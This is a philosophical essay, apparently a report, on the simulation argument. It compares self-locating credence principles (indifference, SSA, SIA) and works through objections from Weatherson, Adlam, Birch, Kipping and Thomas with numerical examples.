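Bostrom replied that credence should change continuously as the situation does. He asked whether Schwitzgebel would be certain of being simulated if everyone was, but certain of not being simulated if even one person was not. He then imagined a person who moves in and out of a simulation on alternate days without noticing. He wrote that people who bet according to such "obstinate odds" would soon use up their children's college funds.

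A commenter named Jeremy replied that an externalist can advise the real Napoleon to bet that he is Napoleon and the others to bet that they are not. If everyone followed this advice, he said, most of them wouldn't go broke. Schwitzgebel agreed, and added that a rational person can go broke just because she knows less than the person she bets against.

This answer is much less convincing when one person alternates between the two situations. Suppose that every day she pays 90 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if she is outside the simulation that day. Every two days she spends $1.80 and gets back $1. She has no way of following an externalist's advice to buy tickets only on the real days. Her losses show that a credence based on evidence she can't recognize is a poor guide to action, though they don't refute externalism as a theory of evidence.

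### When nobody shares my evidence

In *Philosophy in the Newspapers*, Weatherson also argues that perhaps nobody else shares his exact experiences. This argument does not depend on externalism. If he is the only member of the class of people with those experiences, the simulated fraction of that class is either 0 or 1, and he puts it at 0 because he takes himself to be material.

A commenter objected that this assumes what it is meant to prove. The assumption is fair if Weatherson only wants to show that Bostrom hasn't refuted him. But the argument can't help someone who is unsure whether she is simulated, because BIP, applied to such a class, tells her to have a credence of 1 in SIM if she is simulated and 0 if she isn't.

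Restricting indifference to identical experiences also makes tiny differences matter too much. Suppose a machine scans a woman in a white room and creates nine simulated copies of her, identical except for a few random specks of light in their visual fields. Under the restriction, she can use the specks to identify herself as the original. If a technician then adjusted the machine to copy the specks too, her credence in being a copy should jump from 0 to 0.9.

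Some defenders of the simulation argument respond by applying indifference to whole possible worlds. They concede that a person with a complete description of her world could often locate herself in it. If, according to the description, her bookshelf exists only in the original 21st century, then she is not in a simulation. But they ask why she should believe that description rather than a similar one in which the bookshelf exists only in a simulation.

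Suppose there is one original 21st century and nine imperfect simulations of it, all with the same number of people. Exactly one of the ten contains a bookshelf with a particular arrangement of books. There are then ten possible worlds, one for each place the bookshelf might be. Before any observations, it would be odd to think that this arrangement was especially likely to occur in the original, so each world gets the same prior probability. When the woman who owns the bookshelf looks at it, she sees something that exists exactly once in each world, so her observation doesn't favour any of them. Her credence in being simulated is therefore 9/10, even though nobody else in any of the worlds shares her experiences.

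She can still doubt the set-up as a whole. But if she gives 5% credence to the world in which she is the original, she must give a total of 45% to the nine in which she is simulated. This also provides the missing support for P2*, since her evidence is equally likely whether she is the original or simulated.

The drawback is that indifference now applies to hypotheses about what the world is like. BIP was supposed to avoid the contradictions of the old principle of indifference by dealing only with which observer one is, and this approach loses that protection. The ten bookshelf worlds are similar enough for equal priors to seem reasonable, but other cases are harder. For example, humanity might be going to create vast numbers of simulations, but only of intelligent squid. BIP would then give us no reason to suspect that we are simulated, because no humans would be. Someone who compares whole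 worlds must also consider those in which another species simulates humans who wrongly expect to simulate squid. If these worlds have about the same prior probability as the first, we should still suspect that we are simulated. Nobody has given a precise account of how similar two worlds must be to deserve equal priors.

Birch (2013), in *On the Simulation Argument and Selective Skepticism*, objects that the argument requires us to doubt some of our evidence and trust the rest, without a good reason for treating them differently. The bookshelf example gives a reason in a simple case, because all ten worlds contain the same number of simulations and differ only in where the bookshelf is. But if we are simulated, our evidence about computing power also comes from inside the simulation, and equal priors over these ten worlds don't show that we can trust that evidence.

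### Is any credence required?

Weatherson concludes only that Rat may be confident that she is human, not that she ought to be. His reason is that it is "quite plausible" that a high credence is permissible when there is no good reason against it. This standard is very permissive. If it applies whenever there is no physical evidence about who one is, then someone who knows she is one of ten identical duplicates may be 99% confident that she is the seventh.

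The philosopher Emily Adlam accepts this kind of consequence in *Against Self-Location*. She calls uncertainty "superficially" self-locating when the possibilities belong to different worlds. For example, when I wake up without an alarm and wonder what time it is, I am really wondering how long a particular person slept. A biological process determined the answer, and some credences fit that process better than others. Uncertainty is "purely" self-locating when all the possibilities belong to the same world, as they do for Dr. Evil and his duplicate. No such process exists in their case, so Adlam counts any probabilistically consistent credences as rational.

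Adlam also thinks that betting can't determine these credences. Suppose five copies of a sleeping woman receive the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and for a year doctors feed each copy in proportion to her number. When they wake, each must bet on her own number before learning anything about her weight. To win as many bets as possible between them, they should all bet on 1. But if they care more about winnings that go to heavier copies, they should all bet on 10. Adlam argues that neither preference is irrational, so credences based on the bets only reflect whose winnings matter to the person betting. This is a good objection to the argument from group losses, which assumes that everyone's winnings count equally.

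Adlam's answer to Bostrom's series of cases is less successful. If nobody with my experiences is simulated, I can be certain that I am not. She says that this certainty may be about a different claim, that experiences like mine are incompatible with being simulated. That claim becomes false as soon as one such person is simulated, so my credence in it can drop suddenly from 1 to 0. But Bostrom's series is about my credence that I myself am simulated, and a sudden change in the other credence doesn't show that this one may change suddenly too.

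Adlam and Barandes (2026), in *Against Many Worlds*, make a related argument about the interpretation of quantum mechanics in which every possible outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of reality. They argue that if 43 of the 100 marbles in a jar are red, 43% isn't a probability of anything until someone picks a marble. They conclude that the interpretation can't account for the probabilities of quantum theory, because nothing picks out one branch for us to be in. They expect the same problem to affect the simulation hypothesis, but leave the details to future work. Bostrom's case of the hundred prisoners counts against this extension, since a known proportion seems to guide credence there without any random selection.

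Adlam's argument also doesn't apply directly to most ancestor-simulations. By her definition, purely self-locating uncertainty exists only between people with identical experiences, and simulated people's experiences would usually differ from other people's. Adlam answers in a footnote that the proportion of simulated people then matters less, because I can ask instead whether my own experiences are compatible with being simulated. But if they are compatible with both being simulated and not being simulated, the answer doesn't give me a credence, and the proportion may be my best guide.

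Adlam's distinction does not apply to the bookshelf argument, because that argument concerns which possible world is actual. She allows that there can be a right credence about such questions, but thinks indifference about them is reliable only when it matches the process that produced the outcome. No known process decides which possible world is actual. Someone who therefore thinks prior probabilities are a matter of choice can follow Weatherson and remain confident of being human even if f_sim is close to 1. Anyone who rejects his conclusion has to hold that, before seeing any evidence, it would be unreasonable to expect one's own bookshelf to be in the original world rather than in one of its many simulations.

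## How likely simulation is overall under SSA and under SIA

The bland indifference principle (BIP) gives a person a credence in SIM only once she has credences in the possible values of f_sim. Her overall credence is then the average of those values, weighted by how probable she finds each:

Cr(SIM) = Σ Cr(f_sim = x) × x

If someone is 70% confident that nobody is simulated and 30% confident that 99% of people are, her credence that she is simulated (SIM) is about 0.3. The 70% and 30% must reflect all her evidence. Under SIA, that evidence includes her own existence, which favours hypotheses with large populations, so SSA and SIA can lead to very different credences in SIM.

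### Two possible worlds

The following example and its numbers were invented for this report. Suppose there are only two possible worlds, each with a prior probability of 1/2. World A contains one unit of unsimulated people like us (a unit might be 100 billion people) and nobody else. World B contains the same unit, plus 1,000 units of simulated people like us and 9,009 units of posthumans. The fraction f_sim is 0 in A and 1,000/1,001 in B.

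| Rule | Odds of B to A for a person like us | Credence in SIM |
|---|---:|---:|
| SSA, class of people like us | 1 to 1 | about 0.50 |
| SSA, class of all observers | 1 to 10 | about 0.09 |
| SIA | 1,001 to 1 | about 0.998 |

In both worlds, the narrow reference class contains only people like us. Finding that she is such a person therefore gives her no evidence about which world she is in, and her credence in SIM is 1/2 × 1,000/1,001.

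If the reference class is all observers, learning that she is a person like us favours A, because all observers in A are people like us, while only a tenth of the 10,010 units of observers in B are. The odds shift to 10 to 1 in favour of A, and her credence in SIM is 1/11 × 1,000/1,001.

Under SIA, B gets 1,001 times the weight of A because it has 1,001 times as many people like us, so her credence in SIM is 1,000/1,002. Including the posthumans wouldn't change this, because it would multiply B's weight by ten, and her finding that she isn't one of them would then divide it by ten.

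BIP holds in all three calculations, and only the probability of B changes.

The calculation with all observers is a form of the doomsday argument, and it favours early extinction, Bostrom's possibility (1). It counts even more heavily against possibility (2), because if the posthumans in B ran no simulations, only one observer in 9,010 would be a person like us, instead of one in ten. Richmond (2016), in *Why Doomsday Arguments Are Better than Simulation Arguments*, uses a "Doomsday lottery" against Bostrom's conclusions and thinks people sympathetic to doomsday reasoning have particular reason to resist them. Peter Lewis (2013), in *The Doomsday Argument and the Simulation Argument*, concludes instead that the simulation argument succeeds and the doomsday argument fails.

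Bostrom rejects SIA and denies that the doomsday argument is conclusive. In *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, he and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković argued that the doomsday argument depends on assumptions about self-locating credences that one is free to reject. The figure of 0.50 fits this position best.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, argue that the choice of reference class doesn't affect substantive conclusions if the class is large enough for the question. They split the fraction of all observers who are like oneself into a chain of fractions, so that enlarging the class only adds another fraction to the chain. But they note that evidence about one quantity can change beliefs about another if the two are linked in the prior. The example has such a link because simulated people exist only in the world that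 has posthumans, so enlarging the class to include posthumans lowers the credence in SIM.

### Kipping's even odds

The astronomer David Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, combined possibilities (1) and (2) into one hypothesis, that nobody ever simulates conscious beings. On the other hypothesis, one base civilization gives rise to N simulated realities, some of them nested inside others. He gave each hypothesis a prior probability of 1/2 and treated our existence as certain on both. The probability that we live in the base reality is then

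1/2 + 1/(2(N + 1))

which is always above one half. With N = 1,000, the probability of being simulated is 0.4995, exactly as in the first row of the table. Kipping counts realities instead of people, but his treatment of our existence has the same effect as SSA with a class of people like us. Under SIA, the hypothesis with simulations would get N + 1 times the weight of the other, provided each reality had the same number of people.

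In Kipping's model, the fact that we haven't yet created such simulations barely changes the probability that we are simulated, because nearly all simulated realities haven't created any either.

Kipping concludes that the probability of our being simulated is at most one half, but this depends on his priors. Someone who was 90% confident that civilizations run huge numbers of simulations would get a figure close to 0.9 from the same model. His result also depends on how he divides the hypotheses, which is an old problem with giving each one equal credence. Bostrom divided his credence evenly among three possibilities and arrived at about a third, while Kipping combines the first two and arrives at a half.

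### Why SIA favours simulations

Under SIA, the credence in SIM is the expected number of simulated people like us divided by the expected number of all people like us, both calculated from the priors. In the example this is 500/501. Under SSA with the narrow class, the credence is the expected value of the fraction f_sim. A small chance of an enormous population can dominate the SIA calculation, but it has little effect on the SSA credence because f_sim never exceeds 1.

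Xu's post *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, based on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, applies this to the absence of visible aliens. Something seems to stop most planets from producing civilizations that spread through space. SIA favours placing this obstacle after our stage of development, because more civilizations would then reach our stage and more people like us would exist. Several writers have concluded that we will probably fail to expand. Xu replies that they left out simulations. If an intergalactic civilization simulated a trillion times as many people in our apparent situation, per galaxy, as the doomed civilizations would contain, SIA would favour the hypothesis that such a civilization exists by a trillion to one, other things equal.

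Doubts about the simulation argument's premises hardly weaken this result. If someone thinks, before applying SIA, that there is a one in a million chance that conscious simulations are possible and that civilizations run them on this scale, the odds after applying SIA are a million to one in favour. On this reasoning, possibilities (1) and (2) are both extremely improbable.

However, SIA favours large unsimulated populations just as strongly. If we add a third world to the example, with 1,000 units of unsimulated people like us and no simulations, and give each world a prior of 1/3, the credence in SIM under SIA drops from 0.998 to about 0.50. Xu's comparison avoids this by counting people per galaxy, so that a larger universe increases both populations equally.

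Xu and Shulman work out what follows from SIA but do not endorse it. For such problems, they prefer an approach closer to Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, which concerns how to act.

### The presumptuous philosopher

The best-known objection to SIA is a thought experiment in which physicists have two equally plausible theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to do a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, since SIA already makes the theory with more observers a trillion times more likely. Bostrom and Ćirković regard this as "something close to a reductio" of SIA.

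The physicist Ken Olum had defended SIA by suggesting that a theory might deserve a lower prior probability the larger the universe it describes. Bostrom and Ćirković answer with a second story, in which the theories agree about the size of the universe and differ only in how densely observers populate it. The philosopher bets ten thousand dollars against one thousand on the theory with more observers, and loses when an experiment favors the other theory. But his initial odds were a trillion to one and the experiment had a one in a million chance of being misleading, so he is still a million to one confident and accepts the same bet again.

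Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, argues that SIA is better than SSA and that we should consider accepting the philosopher's conclusion. Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, credits him with the further point that nobody should be certain of SIA, so even its supporters should take experiments seriously. In the two-world example, someone who gave equal credence to SIA and to SSA with the narrow class, and averaged their answers, would have a credence in SIM of about 0.75.

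SSA is presumptuous too. In Adelstein's version, archaeologists find strong evidence that quadrillions of prehistoric humans once lived. A philosopher tells them their data must be wrong, because if so many people had lived before us, we would be very unlikely to live so late. SSA supports this reasoning if the prehistoric humans are in our reference class. The figure of 0.09 in the example comes from similarly deciding, without any investigation, that a future full of posthumans is improbable.

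Adelstein also defends the original philosopher directly, using an example with a googolplex of eggs (an unimaginably large number). Either all of them hatch into people or only a few million do. Someone who emerges from an egg has strong evidence that they all hatch, because her own egg would almost certainly have stayed closed otherwise. Adelstein thinks this is clearest if the occupants could think about the question for a few seconds before hatching, and that those few seconds can't change how they should reason.

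But they might, because an occupant who wonders whether her egg will hatch, and then finds that it has, learns something she didn't know. People who had no such earlier existence never learn that they were picked from a set of possible people, and SIA's critics dispute whether they should reason as if they had been. The archaeologist case is a better defence of SIA, because it shows that rejecting SIA doesn't get rid of presumptuous conclusions. SIA's 0.998 is still open to the objection, but the objection is a poor reason for preferring SSA.

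Adelstein also argues that SIA favours an infinite population. The expected numbers of simulated and unsimulated people might then both be infinite, and dividing one by the other would give no answer.

### Birch's charge of selective scepticism

All these calculations take for granted that we can estimate how many simulations there might be. Birch argues that the simulation argument undermines such estimates. He considers three claims:

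- *Good Evidence*: science supports claims about the physical limits of computation.
- *Impoverished Evidence*: my evidence supports no claim that bears on whether I am simulated, such as the claim that I have two real hands.
- *Parity of Evidence*: I know at least as much about my own constitution as about the limits of computation.

Good Evidence, Impoverished Evidence and Parity of Evidence can't all be true. Bostrom needs Good Evidence to show that posthumans could run vast numbers of simulations, and Birch thinks Bostrom also needs Impoverished Evidence to apply BIP. Bostrom would therefore have to reject Parity of Evidence, which means trusting what physics implies about planet-sized computers while doubting that he has hands.

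One defence is that a simulated computer can't be more powerful than the machine running it, so the computers we observe set a lower limit on what is possible outside the simulation. Birch replies that simulators could make a powerful computer seem possible by giving a single observer misleading experiences, without building a powerful simulated computer.

Another defence relies on Elga's case of indistinguishable duplicates. If an unsimulated person and her simulated copy have the same evidence, and she has good evidence about physics, being unsure which of them she is needn't undermine her beliefs about physics. Birch accepts that this could work for exact copies. It could also work for people who differ in other ways, if simulated experiences were as good a guide to the limits of computation as real ones. He sees no reason to think they are, since simulators might give their simulated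 worlds much more permissive physical laws than those of their own world.

### Thomas's repair

The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, agrees that if I am simulated, I know little about the unsimulated world, so he starts by supposing that I am not. My evidence about computers then describes the unsimulated world, and I can use it to estimate the ratio of simulated to unsimulated people. Thomas proves that, if I know only that I belong to a suitable reference class, the odds that I am simulated are at least as high as the expected value of this ratio given that I am not simulated.

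In his example there are two possibilities if I am unsimulated. With probability 0.9 there are no simulated people in the class, and with probability 0.1 there are 100 for every unsimulated person. The expected ratio is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. To see why the odds of being simulated are at least 10, let the probability that I am unsimulated in the world with simulations count as one share:

- Being unsimulated in a world without simulations is nine times as probable, so it gets nine shares.
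- Being simulated in the world with simulations is 100 times as probable, by the same indifference among people that underlies BIP, so it gets 100 shares.

That makes 100 shares for being simulated against 10 for being unsimulated. The odds could be higher, because I might be simulated in some world that the supposition rules out. My credence in SIM should therefore be at least 10/11, or about 0.91, even though, on the supposition that I am unsimulated, there are probably no simulations.

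Like BIP, the proof needs less than SSA. In a working-paper version, Thomas describes SSA as "generally much stronger" than the principle he uses.

This answers the charge of inconsistency, because Thomas doesn't have to trust physics while doubting that he has hands. He supposes that both are as they seem, and shows that this supposition is probably false. Birch had already considered an argument that relies on our evidence only on the assumption that we are unsimulated, and he compared it to a genetic test. Suppose I hear that 60% of people carry a certain gene, but only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure. Birch sees no reason why my credence in being a carrier should then be at least 0.6.

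Whether my credence that I'm a carrier should match the percentage I hear depends on what carriers hear. Suppose 60 people in 100 are carriers and all 40 non-carriers hear "60%". If all the carriers hear it too, my credence should be 0.6. If only six of them do, then 46 people hear it and my credence should be 6/46, or about 0.13, unless carriers in populations with other proportions may hear the same figure. Similarly, Thomas's argument works only if enough simulated people have the kind of evidence about computing that we have. He therefore limits the reference class to people on minor variants of 21st-century Earth. If only one simulated person in a thousand qualifies, the expected ratio is a thousand times smaller, though it might still be large.

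Thomas acknowledges that choosing the class involves a trade-off. A class defined by all of my evidence would leave out nothing relevant, but it might contain no simulated people. A broad class would contain more of them but might leave out evidence that I am unsimulated. For example, the universe seems to be vast, ancient and mostly lifeless, and faking this would take simulators fewer resources than simulating it. If externalism is true and my evidence includes the fact that the universe is like this, I have evidence against being simulated.

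### Priors and suppositions

Thomas's figures of 0.9 and 0.1 are credences conditional on my being unsimulated. Treating them as priors instead makes a great difference. Suppose a world with simulations has a prior probability of 0.1 and contains as many unsimulated people as the world without them.

Under SSA with the narrow class, the credence in SIM is 0.1 × 100/101, or about 0.10. Only one person in 101 is unsimulated in the world with simulations, so my being unsimulated would be strong evidence against that world. If I suppose that I am unsimulated, the probability of that world falls from 0.1 to about 0.001, and the expected ratio falls from 10 to 0.11. Thomas's theorem still holds, but it no longer supports a high credence in SIM.

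Under SIA, the world with simulations gets a weight of 0.1 × 101 = 10.1 and the other gets 0.9. The credence in SIM is 10/11, or about 0.91. If I suppose that I am unsimulated, both worlds return to their prior probabilities, because they contain equally many unsimulated people. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is therefore 10.

A supporter of SSA can therefore accept Thomas's proof and deny his premise that the expected ratio is high. But if she puts the chance of simulations at 10% on the supposition that she is unsimulated, she must give the world with simulations a prior of 101/110, or about 92%. Forecasters usually assume that we are unsimulated, which favours Thomas's reading of their estimates. Under SSA, they should also consider how rare unsimulated people would be if their forecasts came true, but they don't usually do so.

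### Discovering simulations

In the 2003 paper, Bostrom wrote that creating our own ancestor-simulations would be "strong evidence against (1) and (2)", and that we would then have to conclude that we are simulated. In Kipping's model, creating them also raises the probability that we are simulated, from just under one half to nearly 1.

Thomas disagrees, and credits Lewis with the main reason. Most simulated worlds probably don't contain many simulations, so finding simulations in one's own world is evidence that it isn't simulated. Suppose the unsimulated world runs 100 simulated worlds, each of these runs 100 more, and those run none. Then 10,000 of the 10,100 simulated worlds, or about 99%, contain no simulations, while the unsimulated world does contain some.

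Whether the discovery raises or lowers the credence in SIM depends on what it was before. Suppose this hierarchy has a prior of 1/2, a single world without simulations has the other 1/2, and every world has the same number of people like us. After the discovery, we could only be in the unsimulated world at the top of the hierarchy or one of the 100 worlds directly beneath it, so the credence in SIM is 100/101 under both SSA and SIA.

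| Credence in SIM | SSA, class of people like us | SIA |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before the discovery | 0.50 | 0.9998 |
| After the discovery | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Under SSA, Bostrom's reasoning works in this case, because the discovery rules out the hypothesis that nobody runs simulations. Under SIA, that hypothesis was already very improbable, so the main effect is the one Lewis describes, which slightly lowers the credence that we are simulated.

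The result also depends on whether simulated worlds can run conscious simulations of their own. If they never had enough computing power to do so, anyone who knew this and found a real conscious simulation running in her world could conclude that she was not simulated. Thomas adds that we might know only that a laboratory appears to be running simulations. This would make it much more likely that we are simulated only if simulated people were much more likely than unsimulated people to encounter such an appearance, and he sees no reason to think they would be.
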